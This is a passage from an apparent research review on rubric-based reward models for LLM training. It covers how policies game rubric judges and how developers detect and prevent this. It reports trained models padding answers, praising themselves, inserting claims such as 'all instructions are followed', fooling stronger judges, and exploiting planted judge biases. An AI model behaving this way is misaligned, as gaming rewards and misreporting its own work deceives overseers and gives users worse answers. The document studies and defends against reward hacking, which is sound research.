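Pairwise rubrics gave a higher average score, but more than two-thirds of the gain over the preference model came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges other models' writing. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, fell slightly. None of the five tests measures how well the policy itself writes. Jia and colleagues report that the policy's answers showed richer subjective expression and took clearer positions, which could be an improvement or the same drift towards confident answers that Moonshot warned of in Kimi K2.

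### Training the rubric writer

The rubric writers in these systems work from instructions. Training a rubric writer requires a measure of rubric quality, usually whether the rubric helps a judge pick the response that people preferred.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) trains two copies of Qwen3-8B, a rubric writer and a judge, on labelled response pairs from *OpenRubrics*. The writer produces a rubric from the prompt, and the judge reads the rubric and both responses and picks the better one. If the pick matches the label, the copy being trained receives a reward of 1. The copies take turns training, starting with the judge while the writer stays fixed. The writer then trains against the improved judge. Training both at once would be unstable because the writer's rubrics vary widely early on,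 so the judge would have to learn from rubrics that keep changing.

Across a range of judging tests, this rubric writer and judge averaged 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for the earlier *OpenRubrics* models, which had learned by imitating examples. Training the writer before the judge gave an average of 72.4%. The judge also earns a reward for addressing every criterion. Without that reward, the average was 72.6%, and accuracy on a test of precise instructions fell from 41.9% to 25.6%, presumably because the judge skipped criteria.

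Xu and colleagues also report results on writing, which are rare in this literature. On WritingPreferenceBench, a set of preferences between pieces of writing that none of the models had trained on, their judge agreed with the preferred choice 63.2% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the *OpenRubrics* judge and about 50% for guessing. The policy benefited less. After several rounds of training, it scored 57.3 on WildBench's creative tasks with their judge and 57.0 with the *OpenRubrics* judge. On another creative-writing benchmark, their policy scored 39.3, compared with 38.8 for a model trained with Gunjal and colleagues' method. The paper gives no margins of error, and differences this small could easily be noise.

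The rubric writer is trained before the policy and then fixed, and it sees only the prompt. Training the writer improves the rubrics, but they don't adapt as the policy changes. If the policy started putting Python code in its surveys, for example, it would still be graded on much the same criteria.

*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) addresses the danger of bad rubrics. It had two small models write rubrics for 300 difficult response pairs, asked GPT-5 to rate the rubrics, and then measured how often a trained judge picked the right response.

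| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A bad rubric was much worse than no rubric. The ratings exaggerate the difference somewhat, because GPT-5 knew which response was preferred and rated the rubrics partly on whether they favoured it.

To train the writer, Kawabata and Sugawara sample 16 rubrics for each labelled pair and measure how each one changes the judge's confidence in the preferred response, compared with using no rubric. A rubric is helpful if it raises that confidence and the judge picks the preferred response, and misleading if it lowers that confidence and the judge picks the other one. They train the writer to produce helpful rubrics and the judge to recognise misleading ones. When the judge rejects a rubric, it decides without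 one.

This raised the average score on four judging benchmarks from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu3 and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3, compared with judges trained on the same preferences without rubrics. The Qwen3 result matches the ordinary judge's score with rubrics from a model four times as large, but the Tulu3 result is far below the 70.4% achieved with the larger model's rubrics.

The rubric writer in *C2* is given both responses, unlike Xu and colleagues' writer, so it could guess which one is better and write a rubric that describes it. If the better of two toasts has a story about a photocopier, the criterion "includes an anecdote about office equipment" would lead the judge to the right choice and be labeled "helpful". Some of the gain may therefore come from the writer's guesses rather than from better criteria.

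*EvoRubric* (2026) goes furthest by training a single policy to write both answers and criteria at the same time. When writing criteria, the policy earns reward if they are valid, distinguish between answers and agree with peer criteria, and loses reward if they are too many or too long. A fixed set of base criteria always counts towards the answers' scores. In two sets of experiments, *EvoRubric* averaged 56.3 and 61.1 over five measures, compared with 53.2 and 59.1 for a baseline whose evolving rubrics came from outside the policy.

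### Easy criteria and irrelevant ones

A policy that writes its own criteria could raise its reward by writing ones its answers already meet. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, show this happening in mathematics. Their policy solves a problem and writes criteria for the quality of its reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A separate fixed model then checks the reasoning against those criteria. When they rewarded the policy only for writing criteria in the right format, the criteria became easier and easier for it to satisfy.

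Their remedy uses the known answers to check each criterion. A criterion counts only if some attempts meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with a correct answer. Suppose two of four attempts are correct. A criterion met by both correct attempts and one wrong one counts because its correlation is about 0.58, while a criterion met by one correct attempt and one wrong one is excluded because its correlation is 0. The policy's reward for writing criteria is the share of its criteria that count.

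With this reward, the correlation rose during training and the criteria became harder to satisfy. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 34.8% when trained on correct answers alone. It did slightly worse on one set of medical questions. The reward also limits the harm from easy criteria. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the criteria add at most 1, so a wrong answer always scores lower than a correct one, however highly its reasoning is rated.

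Sheng and colleagues also trained the policy on the criteria alone, with no direct reward for correct answers, and it still improved. But they used the correct answers to determine which criteria counted, so the result doesn't show that a policy can supervise itself. They acknowledge that the effect on tasks without checkable answers is unknown.

For a toast, the available checks are weaker. Requiring a criterion to separate the responses rules out trivial criteria but not irrelevant ones, such as "Ends with a metaphor about journeys", which may split the toasts in half. Peer agreement, as in *EvoRubric*, would remove eccentric criteria, but if the peers are other samples from the same policy, they probably share its bias toward journey metaphors.

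*EvoRubrics* (2026), a separate paper despite its similar name, also rewards the rubric writer when the policy can use a rubric to improve its answer. But it measures the improvement with that same rubric, so a criterion about an easily fixed flaw, such as a missing title, could seem very constructive. The reward also includes a term that ties the rubrics to human-defined quality standards, which should help with this problem.

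Training may also favour criteria that are easy to check. In *EvoLM* (2026), which trains the rubric writer and the policy together, the share of criteria about explicit constraints, such as a keyword to avoid, rose from 7.7% for an untrained Qwen3-8B to between 17.2% and 20.3% after training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) presents a similar trend as progress. For a problem about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, its rubric writer required the answer 144, while *EvoLM*'s listed general stages of a solution. Requiring a specific answer is an improvement in mathematics if the writer has solved the problem correctly. For a toast, the same tendency would favour "avoids the word 'journey'" over "sounds like someone who knew her", which is harder to check.

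Of these checks, only agreement with human preferences uses outside evidence about taste. But Xu and colleagues, Kawabata and Sugawara, and Jia and colleagues all use preferences collected before the policy trains, on responses that other models wrote. A rubric writer can agree well with those preferences and still reward a trick that the policy learns later. Repairing a rubric before training has the same limitation.

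A developer could instead occasionally ask people to compare a few hundred of the policy's current toasts and drop any criterion that doesn't predict their choices, much as Sheng and colleagues drop criteria that don't predict correct answers. At Lambert's estimate of $1 or more per comparison, each round would cost at least a few hundred dollars, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model.

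## How trained models game rubrics

When a policy's reward rises but its responses don't improve, the judge may be crediting responses for criteria they don't meet, or the rubric may omit something important. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed their experiments to separate these two failures. A better judge would fix the first but not the second. For example, if a rubric for toasts sets no limit on length, even a perfect judge would reward one that lasts twenty minutes.

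### Credit for criteria the response doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics written by models. For each subject, they ran the training once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judges' rulings but did not affect the reward.

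The two judges were chosen from several candidates after each was compared with the panel's majority verdict on 1,000 prompts per subject. The table gives each type of mistake as a share of all rulings.

| Judge | Wrong credit, medicine | Wrong rejection, medicine | Wrong credit, science | Wrong rejection, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
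| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All three wrongly give credit more often than they wrongly withhold it, and wrongly giving credit is usually more harmful in training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Weng and colleagues tested as a judge, would be very easy for a trained model to game.

To measure gaming during training, Mahmoud and colleagues look at the criteria that the training judge has newly begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these that all three panel models reject. If $N_t$ is the set of newly credited criteria at point $t$ in training, and $J_{i,k}^{(t)}$ is 1 when the whole panel says that the response to prompt $i$ doesn't meet criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, the rate is

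$$E_t = \frac{1}{|N_t|}\sum_{(i,k)\in N_t} J_{i,k}^{(t)}$$

For example, if the judge newly credits 20 criteria and the panel unanimously rejects eight of them, the rate is 40%. Requiring unanimity keeps the estimate conservative.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in medicine, the share of apparent new progress that was false rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. When the researchers repeated the GPT-4o-mini run with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

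The rate could also rise without more gaming. Once a policy has made most of the real improvements it can, fewer of the new credits are deserved, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of them. The panel's scores are better evidence of harm. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. HealthBench scores rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Training with the weak judge still left the policy better than it started, but gaming erased about a fifth of its best HealthBench gain. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

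The panel is the standard in all of these results. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the panel and both judges with pass/fail labels from medical and science experts, using a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising passes and failures. In medicine, the unanimous panel scored 80.5, GPT-OSS-120B 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3. These scores support the view that GPT-4o-mini is the worse judge, but they don't show that the panel is better than GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the 15–21% of credits that the panel rejected in the runs with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge may therefore have been correct.

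### Three common judge errors

For each criterion that the training judge credited and the panel rejected, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining what the judge had failed to check. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types. The bicarbonate rubric, which requires a first dose of 150 mEq and the reasoning behind it, can illustrate the three main types.

| Error | What the judge does | How it could happen with the bicarbonate rubric |
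|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | Checks one part and skips another | The response states the formula but never applies it, and gets credit for "identifies and applies the formula" |
| Treating implied content as stated | Supplies a missing claim or reason from context | The response recommends 150 mEq and a new blood test, and gets credit for explaining why the first correction is only partial |
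| Loose topical matching | Accepts a related statement in place of the required one | The response says that acidosis can be dangerous, and gets credit for saying that this patient's base deficit indicates severe acidosis |

The judge's instructions already required a response to meet every part of a criterion to get credit for it. GPT-4o-mini evidently didn't follow this reliably, so asking a weak judge to be stricter may not help much. Splitting criteria that have several parts would prevent this error, but it wouldn't stop the judge from filling in a reason that the response didn't state.

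In medicine, a panel can usually identify a dose or explanation missing from a response. But an exploitation rate for toasts would count some ordinary differences in taste as gaming.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Several of the researchers also work at Scale AI, so the replication isn't fully independent. They trained the models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and, every 20 steps, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, score the same responses. On difficult HealthBench prompts, GPT-4o-mini's score for the 8-billion-parameter model climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, Claude's score dropped 22 points from its peak.

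A judge that is always too generous by the same amount can't produce this pattern, because its scores would rise and fall with Claude's. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were criteria it wrongly accepted, and it wrongly rejected no more than 3.1% of criteria. By late in training, the responses had become largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response ran to the length limit.

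*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found that policies game weaker judges faster when the judges belong to the same model family. Its experiments used wrong answers to checkable problems, so they don't show how large the effect would be with rubrics.

### A warning sign that needs no panel

Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. The idea is that a policy that has learned the rubric's criteria should tend to follow them even when the rubric isn't in its prompt.

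To measure the gap, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write a response. They then compute the log-probability the policy gives to that response with the rubric in view, $\ell_{\text{cond}}$, and with only the original prompt, $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$. Averaged over prompts, the difference is

$$\Delta_t = \ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{cond}}$$

This value is normally negative and rises towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of response without seeing the criteria. If it stops rising or starts to fall while the reward keeps increasing, the policy is probably learning to get higher scores from the judge in some other way.

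The gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs. It was also useful for deciding when to stop training. Across the three policy sizes, the checkpoint with the best gap scored at most 0.13 points below the panel's highest score, while the checkpoint with the best training reward scored 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the same step had the best gap and the highest panel score, but this match is weak evidence because the panel's score was practically level between steps 250 and 350.

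In the same experiment, before any training, the policy scored 0.75 with the panel in medicine when it could read the rubric. Without the rubric, it never got much above 0.38, even after training. The policy could evidently already meet most of the criteria once it knew them. Much of what it had to learn was how to guess the criteria, and a policy that can't guess them precisely has an incentive to include everything that might be in the rubric.

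The gap can't show what a rubric leaves out, because it is measured against responses written to the rubric. If the rubric for the toast sets no limit on length, a policy could close the gap by learning to write toasts as long as the ones it writes with the rubric in view.

### High scores for worse answers

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the responses of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those of the original model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why.

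| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy covered more, but it padded its answers, drifted off the question and made more mistakes. A stronger training judge reduced the decline in quality but did not prevent it. The overall rating fell by 2.26 in medicine and 1.65 in science when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

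However, the researchers didn't give the models neutral instructions for judging without the rubric. The models had to rate each of the qualities in the table, two of which directly penalise padding. They also had to score a response that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The comparison is therefore between two standards, and the 78.4% figure partly reflects how the researchers worded the second. Their standard is sensible, since a patient would probably also want the shorter, accurate answer.

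Each setting had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the differences between settings. A later study supports the main result in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B three times on medical rubrics, then had two other models compare the trained policies' answers with the untrained policy's, without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy in only 1.2% of pairs, compared with 90.3% for GPT-5.6-luna, so a verdict without a rubric can depend heavily on the judge model.

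### Why the rubric favours longer answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to an imbalance in the criteria. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement. A rubric writer can easily list what an answer about migraines should mention, but can't list every way it could mislead or bore the reader.

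Training changed the responses as this imbalance would predict. The share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, presumably because the policy could add the same advice to see a doctor to almost any answer. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

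This evidence is correlational. The researchers followed the same prompts through training and found that responses that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of their claims that were false was no higher (−0.01), so the extra errors came mainly from making more claims. The imbalance in the rubric may have caused the padding, but length, inclusion and errors could also have increased together for some other reason, such as the judge giving longer answers higher scores. The researchers didn't train another policy with more of the weight on avoidance, which they would need to do to find out.

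They also tested the trained policy on HealthBench prompts, where the panel's overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24. HealthBench's criteria put 22.5% of their weight on avoidance, and Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller decline consistent with that better balance. But the policy never trained on those criteria, and the panel didn't see them when rating the answers, so the balance can't explain the smaller decline. The HealthBench prompts may have given the policy less opportunity to pad.

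*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes the diagnosis and tests its alternative with controlled experiments. To measure harm, the researchers used physician-written criteria, kept out of training, for whether a response makes the right decision for the particular user. After training, the policy's HealthBench score under the usual prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

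Further experiments kept the wording of every training criterion and changed only how the scores were combined. Counting a group of related criteria only when the response met all of them recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge give one mark for the whole list recovered nearly 40%. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing, so length alone wasn't the cause. The proposed explanation is that a weighted sum lets a policy make up for missing the one crucial decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. In a test on the untrained model's answers, adding the name of a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

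This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but most of the loss remained however the scores were combined. The two explanations could also both be true. Summing the scores rewards the policy for each addition, and a rubric with few prohibitions doesn't penalize the padding that comes with it.

### Planting a bias to see when gaming begins

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of the judge's biases or the true quality of each response, so it's hard to tell when gaming starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by giving the judge a bias they know about. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the response against the rubric, from 0 to 1, and the other only checks for a planted feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

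$$r = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. A toast that meets 60% of the rubric and congratulates itself earns 1.1, more than a perfect toast that doesn't. The policy learns from the total, but the researchers can track the two parts separately.

They trained Qwen3-4B on the HealthBench dataset and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Each run had one of four planted features: particular words, warm or polite phrases, self-praise, or a fixed layout. They define the start of gaming as the first step where the bonus adds enough to the average reward and the feature appears in enough of the top-scoring responses. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so they tried 12 combinations and used the most common starting step.

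The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appears in responses that the clean score rates as good and as weak during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both, and a lower ratio means it is more common in weak responses.

| Planted feature | Dataset | Step at which gaming began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or polite phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
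| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Warm or polite phrases | VerInstruct | Never | Not reported |
| Fixed layout | HealthBench | Never | Not reported |

The policy learned to exploit a feature sooner when that feature wasn't associated with worse responses. Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary training then reinforces the feature along with the good responses that happen to contain it. A health answer can end with "feel free to ask" and still be good, whereas early responses containing self-praise tended to be weak, so their low clean scores counteracted the bonus. This pattern is plausible, but six runs are too few to establish it firmly.

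Wang and colleagues think the policy missed the other two biases because it hardly ever produced those features on those tasks. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) supports this. In its experiment on mathematics problems, a policy produced the behaviour needed to exploit a planted loophole only 5 times in 76,800 samples, and never went on to exploit it. A serious bias in a judge may therefore do no harm in one run but ruin a longer run or one on different prompts.

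Once the policy discovered a trick, the trick spread faster if the policy could perform it easily. On HealthBench, the share of responses with the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The share with the fixed layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and doubling the bonus made no real difference. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time.

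Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The policy trained on VerInstruct with the bonus also followed instructions worse than before training. But it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have chosen the self-praising policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge has a similar bias.

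The paper also describes an agent that looks for gaming in the training logs without seeing the clean scores. It compares early and late responses, guesses what trick the model learned, and then searches for the step where the trick took hold. The best version's estimate was off by 20 steps on average, while simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the gaming in three of the six runs. All six runs contained gaming, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

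CHERRL's planted biases are cruder than real ones. Each run has a single bias with a large, all-or-nothing bonus, and the policy is one small model. A real judge may slightly favour confident prose, long answers and familiar metaphors, and the policy could exploit all these biases together without making any one of them obvious.

### Gaming in creative writing

Models also game rewards in writing tasks, though there is less evidence about this. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes creative-writing models that learned to write too much and to append praise or justifications of their own work. When the reward was a learned preference model, the appended text made up about 22% of the average response's length, compared with 10% for a model that had only imitated examples and 4% for one trained with a language model as the judge. None of these rewards was a prompt-specific rubric, but the behaviour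 is the same as the self-justification that Moonshot banned for Kimi K2.

Rubric training may do less harm to writing than to medical advice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the two models that judged without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy's writing, choosing the untrained policy's in 0% and 1.4% of pairs. They also preferred the trained policy in dialogue, but less often. The paper doesn't settle why, but suggests that a writing policy may integrate new material while a medical one just appends it. For example, more sensory detail can improve a story, but a reply about a feverish baby gets worse if the parent has to read two pages to find out whether to call a doctor.

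But AI judges may also be easier to fool about writing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning models as judges learned to fool the stronger judge meant to catch them. They reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, the benchmark on which Kimi K2 scored 85.0%. A panel of frontier models could make the same mistake, and the writing would contain no missing dose or false claim to reveal it.

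## Rubrics designed to resist gaming

To make a rubric harder to game, developers have prohibited tricks they had already seen, written finer criteria for telling the best responses apart, searched for loopholes before training started, or varied which criteria count at each step.

### Prohibiting known tricks

Huang and colleagues saw gaming mostly in the first training runs of Rubicon, a system built for creative writing and empathy. These runs covered only a few capabilities, and the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, so its reward rose without any real improvement. The researchers examined responses with abnormally high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks, and wrote a separate rubric to counter them, which they used in all later stages of training.

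It covers two habits, praising the user's question at the start and praising the response itself. Kimi K2's published prohibitions target the same two. The judge follows these steps:

1. Read the whole text and separate the main answer from any added explanation.
2. Isolate the first sentence, which ends at the first full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or line break.
3. Decide whether that sentence compliments the user's question, with a word such as "great", "interesting" or "important".
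4. Search the text for praise of the response. This may be a sentence that calls the response excellent, or an approving comment that follows "Note:" or appears in bold.
5. Answer true or false for each habit and copy out the offending text.

If either answer is true, the response gets a reward of zero, regardless of its quality. For example, "This is a great question" fails, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" passes because it praises the field, not the question. Having the judge copy out the text is a sensible precaution because it lets a person quickly check whether the judge applied the rule correctly.

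The narrow definitions make the rubric easy to apply, but a policy can evade it by moving the compliment to the second sentence, as it can with K2's ban. A toast that begins "You're clearly a very kind colleague" also gets past the third step because it praises the user instead of the question, though K2's rule would catch it. Huang and colleagues describe their filter as deterministic, but the version they published is a prompt for a language model, which can make mistakes.

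*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in the experiments, the model inserted remarks such as "all instructions are followed" into its responses, and the judge gave it credit it hadn't earned. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean response without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires a complete response whose last sentence doesn't break off. A response earned a reward only if it met every criterion, including these two.

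"Weird artifacts" is much broader than Rubicon's wording. It could cover tricks nobody had thought of, such as Python code in a literature survey, but the judge has to decide what counts as weird. The criterion about the last sentence is probably meant to catch responses cut off by the length limit. It works for instructions, but a short story that stops mid-sentence on purpose would fail it.

Neither team measured how much its prohibitions helped. Huang and colleagues report that training became more stable, with fewer sudden jumps in reward, and that they could run it for longer. They give no figures and report no comparison of runs with and without the defence. He and colleagues removed their two criteria and found that the model again tended to produce artifacts and overlong responses, but they don't say how often.

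They had also trained their judge on rulings by human experts, which raised its F1 score for agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. In their experience, the untrained judge was easier to game. The whole system raised the model's score on their own benchmark from 51.4 to 58.1, but this gain combines the effects of the rubrics, the better judge and the prohibitions.

Prohibitions can also punish legitimate content. Rubicon's rubric flags approving notes about a response's completeness, structure or sources. If a health answer ends with "Note: these doses follow the current national guideline", the judge could treat the note as self-praise and give the answer zero, even though the reader would want to know it. Rubicon's wording allows an honest caveat, such as "Note: I don't know your local rules", because it contains no praise. More worryingly, Moonshot reports that K2's prescriptive rules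 also discouraged hedging and may have made the model overconfident.

Banning one trick doesn't remove the incentive to find another. The Rubicon model's made-up story about its solo trek through the Alps would pass the filter against opening praise and self-praise, because it contains neither. There's no evidence that the ban caused the model to invent the story. But the researchers built the filter from tricks that had already produced suspiciously high rewards, and a moving but made-up memory may earn a high reward without looking suspicious.

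### Sharper criteria for the best responses

Two toasts can both be free of tricks and still differ in quality, and a prohibition does nothing to separate them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric most needs to be accurate among the best responses. They consider training that maximises the reward $r$ while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the original model $\pi_0$. The ideal result is a policy

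$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so the probability of a response grows exponentially with its reward. For example, suppose the original model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The top-scoring tenth of its responses would make up about 63% of what the trained policy writes, and the bottom half would make up less than 1%. Confusing a terrible toast with a poor one then does almost no harm, because the policy will rarely write either, but confusing a good toast with an excellent one matters a great deal.

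Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward can score most responses incorrectly and still work nearly as well as a perfect one, as long as it ranks the top 10% correctly and the policy moves a moderate distance from the original model. If the reward scores the top responses incorrectly, training seems to go well at first, but then the win rate collapses.

This is a good argument for accurate scoring at the top of the scale, but it doesn't describe gaming very well. The derivation assumes the reward depends only on true quality, so two equally good toasts always get the same score. It therefore can't represent a trick like self-praise, which can raise a toast's score without making it better.

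In this method, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt. A program then scores a pool of strong responses from other models and picks the two highest-scoring ones. GPT-4.1 compares these two and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria in the rubric to distinguish them. The scoring and revision then repeat with further pairs.

One printed example is a medical question about a girl with pain near the inner corner of her eye, chills and double vision. Both leading answers diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and score 18 out of 20, but only one says she needs an urgent scan to confirm it. GPT-4.1 adds a 2-point criterion for mentioning the scan and a 1-point criterion for noting that the clot may affect other nerves. The scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

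Adding the scan improves the rubric, since a doctor would want to confirm the diagnosis quickly. Adding the remark about other nerves is more doubtful, because it rewards yet another fact that a policy can include in its answer. The revised rubric also adds a criterion worth 3 points for avoiding a wrong main diagnosis, although another 3 points already depend on giving the right one. GPT-4.1's instructions forbid penalising the same error twice.

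The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with different versions of the rubrics to test the method. The win rates in the table are against Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size that reasons before answering. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where 16 leading models contributed responses.

| Rubric used in training | General prompts, win rate | Health, win rate | HealthBench | Finance, win rate |
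|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% |
| Refined with four great pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% |

Better responses led to better rubrics, though most of the improvement came from using any rubric at all. On the general prompts in the table, the win rate rose from 5.2% before training to 31.3% after training with the original rubrics, and refinement added at most 8.4 points. Refinement still mattered, because fine-tuning the model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gave 35.9%, and only the rubrics refined with great pairs beat that.

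In longer training runs, more refined rubrics delayed the decline in performance but didn't prevent it. The decline began after about 60 steps with the less refined rubrics and after about 160 with the most refined ones.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both so that disagreements between two models wouldn't obscure the effect of the refinement, but as a result the win rates mostly measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because they use physicians' criteria, though they could still favour a policy that has learned to mention more things.

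In health, refining rubrics with great pairs added penalties and prohibitions less often than refining them with good pairs. This makes sense because excellent answers contain few obvious faults to prohibit. But it also means the method may do little about the shortage of avoidance criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics.

For one of the two general prompt sets, the researchers chose prompts that have an objectively better answer and left out creative writing, citing "Tell me a good bedtime story" as a request with many good answers. This is a reasonable way to get a clean experiment, but whether a toast is excellent or merely great may depend on the audience.

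### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for bad responses that could get full marks, a flaw that comparing two excellent responses won't reveal. Before any training, their system, RubricArmor, has one language model attack the rubric and another repair it.

Suppose a simple rubric for the retirement toast requires the colleague's name, her thirty years of service, a length under two minutes and an invitation to raise a glass. The attacker has to write a complete toast that meets all four criteria but still fails badly, and state what is wrong with it. The toast might thank her for thirty years and then explain how much money the company will save without her.

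The judge that will later score responses in training checks whether the toast gets full marks. Another model, without access to the rubric or the scores, decides whether the stated fault is present and seriously harms the response. If both checks succeed, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault, such as adding the criterion "treats her retirement as something to celebrate". The system accepts the new rubric only if the insulting toast now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the valid criteria are intact. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

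This can expose both ways a policy games a rubric. An attack succeeds whenever the judge gives full marks, whether because the rubric leaves something out or because the judge credits a vague criterion too generously. In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, an error the original rubric didn't check for.

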